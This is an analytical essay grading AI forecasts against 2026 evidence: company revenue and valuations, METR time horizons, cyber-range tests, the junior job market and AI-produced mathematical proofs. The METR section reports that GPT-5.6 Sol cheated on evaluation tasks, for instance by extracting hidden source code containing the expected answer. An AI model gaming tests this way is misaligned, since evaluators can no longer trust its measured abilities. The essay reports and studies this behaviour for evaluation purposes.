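OpenAI's slowdown came later and was more abrupt. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to FutureSearch. But its run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Landymore, citing *Wall Street Journal* sources, attributes this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and to existing customers not spending more.

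In response, OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Advertising had a run rate of $1 billion at the end of August, about 2% of the company's total, so it would have to grow enormously to make up for weak sales elsewhere.

OpenAI's operating loss grew from $12.3 billion in the second quarter to $13.5 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, so its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.84 to about $1.35. Landymore reports that the third-quarter loss was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding.

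A company's net loss can grow much larger without the company spending more cash. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter, but its net loss was $21.3 billion, of which $12.4 billion was a change in the estimated value of investors' rights.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also expected the leading company to spend more than it earned. They projected that OpenBrain would have computing costs of $40 billion and revenue of $35 billion in 2026, a gap of $5 billion before salaries and other expenses. OpenAI had operating losses of almost $26 billion in the second and third quarters alone.

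### Market value

The scenario values the leading AI company at $500 billion in June 2025 and about $1 trillion in April 2026. For the end of 2026, the AI Futures Project cited $2.5 trillion in its February grading, but the scenario's authors gave $3 trillion in a later discussion.

Actual valuations lagged the predictions at first, then mostly caught up. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, and raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). An earlier expectation was $2 trillion.

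Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion during the day, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (2026). Forlini reports that the shares were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, which puts Anthropic's value at roughly $2.2 trillion.

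| Value of Anthropic | Share of $2.5 trillion | Share of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | 60% | 50% |
| $1.75 trillion (first close) | 70% | 58% |
| $2.2 trillion (4 December) | 87% | 72% |

The December value is about 0.93x the predicted pace for the $2.5 trillion target and 0.86x for $3 trillion, measured on a logarithmic scale from OpenAI's $300 billion valuation when the scenario came out. The lower target is still within reach this year, since the shares would need to rise about another 15%, but a price that moves this much within three weeks is a noisy measure of progress. OpenAI is further behind, with a latest private valuation target of $1.25 trillion.

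Kokotajlo and colleagues also predicted that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026, led by OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that had made best use of AI assistants. They did not name an index. The natural test is the change in a broad US index from its last close of 2025 to its last close of 2026, so the prediction cannot be judged until 31 December.

The claim that OpenBrain would lead the rise is mostly wrong if taken literally, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares until mid-November. But private investors had been raising the two companies' valuations all year. Anthropic raised money at a $380 billion valuation in February, about a quarter of its value at the offer price nine months later.

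### Revenue as a measure of capability

Kokotajlo has argued that the leading companies' revenue is fairly directly related to what AI can do in the real world. If he is right, their revenue is some of the best evidence that *AI 2027* is on track, and stronger evidence than test scores.

Steve Newman, who writes about the pace of AI progress, interpreted similar numbers differently in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $60 billion. He considered that extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but very low for systems as capable as these appear on measures such as time horizons and GDPval, a test built from professional work tasks. He argued that customers would be paying far more for AI if it could do everything those scores suggest. He thinks the gap reflects the difficulty of fitting AI into businesses and weaknesses that the tests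 miss.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Newman compares revenue with benchmark scores taken at face value, while Kokotajlo compares it with a forecast. *AI 2027* predicted both scores and revenue. The team's February grading found that scores on a leading coding test had risen more slowly than predicted and revenue slightly faster. Customers were therefore paying more for a given score than *AI 2027* had assumed, even if much less than the score seemed to justify.

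A single company's revenue is a poor guide to how capable its models are because it also depends on competition and prices. FutureSearch reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on AI fell from about 50% in 2023 to between 27% and 29% in early 2026, while its models improved greatly. OpenAI also priced GPT-5.6 at half what Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 per unit of input text. Lower prices can reduce revenue without making a model any less capable. Total industry revenue isn't affected when customers switch between companies at the same price, but it is still affected by price changes.

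Even the industry's total revenue reflects both better models and wider adoption of existing ones. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to start using them. They think the 2026 surge may be a single jump caused by coding agents, like the one after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and then slowed to threefold growth. Or each new level of ability may open another market, in which case fast growth could continue for as long as the models improve.

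OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is now roughly a thousandth of world GDP. If it kept tripling every year, it would match today's world GDP in about six years. You and Bye use this extrapolation, which they do not consider a reasonable forecast, to show that either growth slows within those six years or AI transforms the economy. Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are weak evidence for a slowdown, since customers may have moved to a competitor.

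## What tests of AI agents show

Test scores measure a model's abilities more directly than revenue does, but a test can include only tasks that someone can write down and grade. Aschenbrenner's predictions and those in *AI 2027* hold up well against the results of such tests, though less well as the tests get closer to ordinary work.

### Science questions and longer thinking

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models. Aschenbrenner highlighted GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. When he wrote, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on its Diamond subset, and he expected the benchmark "to fall in the next generation or two". Dubach reports later scores of 88.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without tools and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with extended reasoning.

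GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 14 months after the essay, and was one generation after GPT-4 by OpenAI's numbering. Aschenbrenner did not say what score would count as the benchmark falling, but Epoch AI now describes the benchmark as close to its ceiling, so the prediction was right by any sensible threshold.

Aschenbrenner's claim about longer thinking was bolder. He imagined a model using millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to work on a single hard problem. If models could work for the equivalent of months instead of minutes, he wrote, the result would be "an insane jump in capability". Within four months OpenAI launched o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. Dubach credits him with using research on the Go-playing program AlphaGo to predict a type of model that did not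 yet exist. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until April 2024 and may have known what was coming, but Dubach argues that even the AI companies had not yet agreed that the approach would work.

The size of the jump is harder to score, because companies improved training, tools and reasoning at the same time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. Longer thinking probably contributed to several of these. Aschenbrenner was right about the method and the direction, but on most tests the best models still cannot do work that would take a person months.

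### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely cited evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and defines the length of each as the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to a very slow attempt.

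An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated, rescore them, and fit a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The curve has a standard shape, called logistic, which amounts to a rule about odds:

odds of success = (*H* ÷ *t*)^*k*

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *H* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/*k*). For an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a *k* of 1, the curve gives these chances:

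| Time a human needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length, which the curve does not show. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

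### The newest measurements

Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, meaning that it would complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

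| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | None reported with the figure |

METR (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.5, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the one for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Astra figure is less solid. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes it from The Information and also reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the figure refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, the horizon grew 3.3-fold in the seven months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra, doubling every four months.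 This fits the reported trend, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR's test had too few tasks that were hard for the model. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model often fails. Its set had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve to each sample. When only a few tasks are hard enough to matter, leaving out two or three changes the estimate a lot. In March, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks and that none was longer than 30 hours. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that length. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours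 on this set are unreliable.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain, because METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the set it introduced in January and estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how this uncertainty affects the results. An error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change how fast they improve.

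An exception would be an error that grows with task length, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one important case, in which METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem using a more flexible curve. For the 26 models he studied, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so some of the growth in earlier years required less improvement in ability than it seemed to.

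Models have also begun to cheat more. In June, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so even a perfect set of long tasks would not have given one clear number.

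### The misdrawn graph in *AI 2027*

A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed the 80% time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, rising until March 2027, when it would reach tasks that take a skilled person years. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared METR's measurements with two versions of this forecast. Progress had been 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph.

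Much of the gap comes from a programming error. On the intended curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 4 months, the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.9. The code instead applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon. Doubling a horizon of 4 minutes gives 8 minutes, but doubling its logarithm gives 16. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that the published curve rose faster in 2025 than almost all of the model's trajectories, but reached a similar horizon at the start of 2027.

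A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, had exposed another fault in the same graph in June 2025, well before the authors themselves found the coding error. They had drawn the curve with a simpler formula instead of their forecasting model, and the formula allowed only crudely for AI speeding up its own development. This mattered because Kokotajlo and Alexander had publicly pointed to new AI models landing near the curve as early support for their forecast.

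They apologized for the error and for not using a real trajectory. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had meant to use one but ran out of time. They also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a separate bug in the model. But they thought titotal exaggerated the graph's importance. The text beside it described the 15% rule and did not attribute the curve to the model. They also argued that they had understated their case, because the misdrawn curve required faster growth in 2025 than the model did, so the same test results would have looked better against the model.

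That last argument is sound, but it does not make 1.04x the right score for the published forecast, because readers saw the graph and not the trajectory. The AI Futures Project also published the trajectory only in late 2025 or after, when it already knew most of that year's results. A strict score for the graph is 0.66x, and 1.04x is better read as a check on the reasoning behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project thinks its newer model would have given a pace between the two if it had existed in April 2025.

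Neither figure tests the steep part of the curve, which is still to come. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's units and estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. The horizon would have to double about once a month from then to reach even one working year (about 2,000 hours) by March 2027. At the reported 3.6 months per doubling, it would get there in the summer of 2028.

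### Computer-using agents and coding agents

Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that could order food or add up expenses, but that the agents would struggle to gain widespread use. The AI Futures Project graded this as correct. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and agents of this kind did struggle to find users. The prediction was fairly safe, since OpenAI had already released an earlier agent, Operator, which the scenario names.

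The scenario was also right that coding agents would do better than personal assistants. It describes coding agents as working more like employees, making substantial changes to code on their own and sometimes saving hours or days. The AI Futures Project called this fairly accurate and cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by September 2025 was generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million. It doubted that people would instruct these agents through office chat programs such as Slack, as the scenario describes.

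In the scenario, coding agents in early 2026 can handle a day's work but fail at unfamiliar long tasks. METR's tests support the claim about a day's work, with some reservations. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. This is longer than a working day, but the confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, and an employee would be expected to succeed more than half the time. Opus 4.6 reliably solved only 4 of METR's 19 software tasks that take more than eight hours.

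The claim that agents would fail at long tasks holds up less well. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run), and to one that ported a large game to a new system. Each project would take a person working alone weeks or months. These successes show that length alone was a smaller obstacle than the scenario suggests. They do not contradict a prediction about unfamiliar tasks, because all three projects were very precisely specified and engineers have built browsers and compilers many times before.

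Cotra's reason is that people can rarely split a one-hour job such as fixing a bug, because each step depends on the one before, but they routinely divide a month-long project among themselves. If every long project could be split this way, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on a project of any size by managing copies of itself. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Dividing it also takes a sense of the whole project, which is closer to judgment than to coding.

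### Hacking

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to nearly match the best human hackers by February 2027. That date has not arrived, but results from 2026 suggest that the prediction was not too optimistic and may have been too cautious.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether advanced AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute's 1 December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, found that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

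The conditions favored the models. Nobody was defending the network, the models' usual safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. A success rate against a simulated network also does not show how a model compares with the best human hackers, who face defenders that respond. On the other hand, the institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, and both models did original security research during the test. Anyone scoring the prediction in February will still need a direct comparison with top human hackers, or evidence from real networks, to call it met.

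### From test scores to ordinary work

METR does not claim that its time-horizon graph shows AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, but engineers and investors share it as a sign of this, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's human testers start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so a two-hour task might take much less time for someone who knows the project. Few jobs consist of self-contained problems with answers that a program can check. When METR judged AI work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

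METR's November update included more work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely cause is that companies improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but badly where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

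An Epoch AI study found a similar shortfall in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models with the highest scores on its general index of ability. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees. One employer's standard is a narrow basis for conclusions about office work in general, but this test is more relevant to employers than a benchmark score is.

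Naam estimates the gap from data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. His ratios imply an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with the 26.7 hours he reconstructs from benchmark scores. He finds that the *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times too high for the models in both companies' data.

Those ratios are probably too large. If Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, then 26.7 hours is high for the 80% horizon of the models that came before it. With a *k* of 1, Astra's 80% horizon would be 10 hours, about 50 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If a quarter of the requests at a company are impossible or hopelessly vague, even a perfect model would succeed at only 75% of them and so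 have no 80% horizon. A fair comparison would need the success rate of people given the same requests. But a 50-fold gap is too large to attribute to such requests without evidence that they are common.

Whether Aschenbrenner was right that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025/26 depends on which of these results counts. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience on average. By early 2026 the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take such people a full day, and AI agents are typically several times faster when they succeed. His claim therefore came true before his deadline for self-contained technical problems. He was wrong if he meant that an employer could give a model a graduate's job, since the best models of late 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its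 own staff.

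## What AI has done in actual use

Most of Altman's and Amodei's dated predictions are about AI's effects in the world, which test scores don't measure. They predicted that AI would work in companies, write most software and make discoveries. *AI 2027* added predictions about jobs. The evidence is uneven. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but researchers have to separate AI's effect on employment from everything else that affects hiring.

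### Agents in the workforce

Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) quotes Altman as writing that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies".

The first part came true for programming, where customers were already paying for agents such as Claude Code, but hardly at all for personal assistants that operate a computer.

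There is much less evidence for a change in what companies produced. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he did not think AI's productivity was yet behind a substantial part of US economic growth. He attributed the growth to data center spending by investors who expect AI to pay off later. His commercial interest in saying the opposite makes the admission more credible. Some software companies may still have produced much more in 2025 without noticeably changing the national figures. But You and Bye thought coding agents became useful to a much larger market only around the end of that year, which would put most of the effect in 2026.

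In *The Gentle Singularity* that June, Altman made the easier claim that agents could already do real cognitive work, which doesn't cover what companies produce. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks the January claim as missed. That seems a little harsh for a sentence containing "may" and "first". He was right that agents would start doing paid work in 2025, but probably about a year early on company output.

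The case is stronger for 2026, when agents completed the large software projects that Cotra cites. But these were demonstrations on precisely specified projects, and they don't show that ordinary companies ship more software.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year. He made the forecast aloud rather than in an essay, but people quote it at least as often as anything he wrote.

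He did not make clear whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded in autumn 2025, just after the deadline, that the prediction had not come true, although he called the situation somewhat complicated. AI Forecast Ledger also lists it as missed.

A narrower reading covers only Anthropic's code, and AI's share of that code depends on which lines are included. Greenblatt thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, meaning added to the company's permanent software. He thought the share was larger for scripts that are run once and thrown away. For example, if a programmer writes 100 lines of a product by hand while an agent writes 300 lines of the product and 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, AI has written 75% of the product but 93% of all the code.

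Even at Anthropic, the 90% forecast was probably not met on time. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic", a weaker claim than 90%, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI.

The percentage of code written by AI also has no clear relationship to how much useful work gets done, as Greenblatt points out. Amodei himself distinguishes writing all of the code from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing, installing software, managing cloud computers and improving a product over many versions. An AI could therefore write all of a company's code while the company still needed most of its engineers.

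### Jobs

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote of late 2026 that "AI has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones". It predicted turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers because AI would be able to do everything that a computer science degree teaches. People who could manage and check teams of AIs would earn a great deal, and business gurus would tell job seekers that familiarity with AI was the most important skill on a résumé.

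The job market for beginners is weak. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US listings for software jobs rose 15%, in a recovery led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers fell 20%. Hollingsworth and Forster's *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) puts the unemployment rate for recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1%. Graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies are all more likely to have jobs.

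It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Hollingsworth and Forster of the Associated Press attribute the high unemployment rate partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom. A glut of graduates can raise the rate even if the number of jobs stays the same. If 1,000 graduates compete for 960 jobs, 4% are unemployed, and with 33 more graduates the rate is 7.1%. Software hiring also surged during the pandemic, and postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

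The 20% fall is better evidence for the scenario, because a glut of graduates raises the unemployment rate without reducing the number of young developers with jobs. A general slump in software would reduce that number, but it should have hit experienced developers too, and employers were advertising for more of them. Something had made beginners in particular less attractive, and AI is the obvious candidate, since it does best at the small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give to new hires. But companies that overhired during the pandemic might also have stopped recruiting beginners first.

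Companies' own explanations for layoffs are not much help in determining whether AI caused them. In March 2026 Altman said that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI "whether or not it really is about AI", according to Fortune (2026). He called this "AI washing", though he also thought the threat to jobs was real.

More recent figures are weaker for software as a whole. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) used data on openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide and job changes among 124 million professionals. It found in November that demand for engineers had stalled and openings for designers were at a record low. Product managers, who decide what software should do, were doing best. Tech companies were still hiring quickly, but mostly outside software.

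His findings partly fit the prediction that people who direct AI would do well, since deciding what to build becomes more valuable when building is easy. But managing a product is not the same job as supervising a team of AIs, and we would need data on pay, not just the number of openings, to tell whether anyone is, in the scenario's words, "making a killing".

The line about résumés was accurate. Rachitsky lists AI skills among the things everybody in tech now needs. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a Tulane University student, Jack Zemke, who had sent out hundreds of applications with almost no response. He got his first job, at a civil engineering firm, because he had worked on an AI search tool and the firm wanted an "evangelist" for the technology. His story also supports the claim that AI creates some jobs, though that claim was so modest that it was unlikely to be wrong.

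The claim about computer science degrees is true of problems that fit in an exam. Amodei reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, outscored everyone who had ever taken one of Anthropic's engineering interviews. Overall, *AI 2027* was right about the state of the junior job market and at least partly right about the cause.

Amodei has made the much larger prediction that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Counting from January 2026, it is due between 2027 and 2031.

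### New mathematics

Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights. Among the executives' predictions that gave a date, this one has the strongest supporting evidence, nearly all of it from mathematics between August and November 2026.

Much of it concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann studied the zeta function, which starts from the sum

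ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and extends it to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no finite value. The places where the function equals zero determine how far the primes stray from their average pattern. Apart from one family that mathematicians understand completely, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly 1/2. If no zero has a real part above some number θ, then the count of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^θ.

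In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A staff member had asked it to attempt the whole hypothesis. It failed, but found this smaller result along the way.

On 6 October OpenAI published a proof by its internal model that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Before then, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the possible range. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. OpenAI's result limits the error in the standard estimate of that count to roughly 10^21, or about 5% of the total, and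 Alpöge's limits it to roughly 10^12.

Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output, and two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several independent checkers then checked the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

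Alpöge contributed a great deal himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites a description of the work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort. The proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but it is weaker evidence that an AI can figure things out by itself.

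OpenAI's October release is better evidence for that. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a subscription product.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release in detail:

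| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 (9%) |
| Of those, fully solved | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs by 10 October | 14 |

The share of counterexamples matters because a computer can sometimes find one by searching through enough cases, whereas most of these results are general proofs, which need an argument. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about as much, including them raises the cost per success to around $1,000 to $11,000, which is still cheap for an open problem.

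The results go beyond the primes. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this for whole-number solutions since 1970. In September OpenAI's internal model had also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that anyone had solved. Rumors circulated about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

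Even readers who accept all of these theorems could dispute whether they contain insights. The paper on the 7/8 result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and at least one early reader saw little originality in it. But the mathematician Frank Calegari described the result as something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full Riemann hypothesis. A good deal of human mathematics also comes from combining known methods that nobody had managed to combine. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have since worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering".

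The objection is stronger against the proof of the full hypothesis. Nobody understands that proof yet, so it has not yet provided an insight, if an insight must be something a person can learn from. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas.

Altman's claim is correct even on a strict reading, because the 7/8 proof was new, important and comprehensible to experts. But he named no field and was writing about science in general. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can check a proof immediately, whereas a new idea in biology needs an experiment, which may take months.

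### Powerful AI, part by part

Proving unsolved theorems is also one of the examples in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which he repeated in January 2026. AI systems had met some of the definition's six parts by December.

| Part of the definition | What AI had shown by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields | Shown in mathematics, but not across most fields |
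| Has every interface that a remote worker has, and uses them with more skill than the best people | Has the interfaces, but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for ordinary employees |
| Does tasks lasting hours, days or weeks alone, asking for clarification when it needs to | About half of self-contained software tasks that take a person a work week |
| Can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Possible in principle for any equipment that takes commands from software |
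| Can run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed | Number of copies plausible; agents typically work several times faster than people |
| Copies can work separately or together | OpenAI has run groups of about 10,000 agents on mathematics |

The first part gives three examples. AI has proved unsolved theorems, and it has written difficult codebases from scratch, at least when the specification was exact. There is no agreed test for the third example, "extremely good novels".

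METR's November tests suggest that current models fall furthest short on skill across most fields. Amodei has argued that an uneven set of strengths may not matter, because AI is improving fairly evenly in every direction. The results of autumn 2026 so far count against that argument, because models went well past most mathematicians while still struggling with tasks that depend on judgment.

For the third part, Amodei requires a model to know when to stop and ask a question, as a good employee would. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so a high score does not show that a model can do this.

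OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 chips, so running two million copies on them would take 20 copies per chip. This is plausible because companies already serve many users at once from the same chips. Speed is further from what Amodei predicted, since "several times faster" is below the bottom of his range.

Powerful AI in Amodei's sense had therefore not arrived by early December 2026. His "as early as 2026", written in October 2024, was only an earliest date, one to two years away. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", which moved the earliest date to 2027, although he presented this as what he had said before.

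### Anthropic's official date

Anthropic made a firmer prediction in March 2025, when it told the White House's science and technology office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Greenblatt noticed that the company and Amodei used weaker words elsewhere, such as "could", and assumed they meant a chance of around 50%.

He also turned the definition into three testable abilities. AI would have to do virtually all AI research without human help, at least as fast as human staff. In most fields, it would have to do virtually all of the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory. It would also have to be capable of the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all at once, since there might not be enough chips. He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start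 of July 2027. Staff at AI companies could easily judge the first. Outsiders might have to wait if companies kept their best models private.

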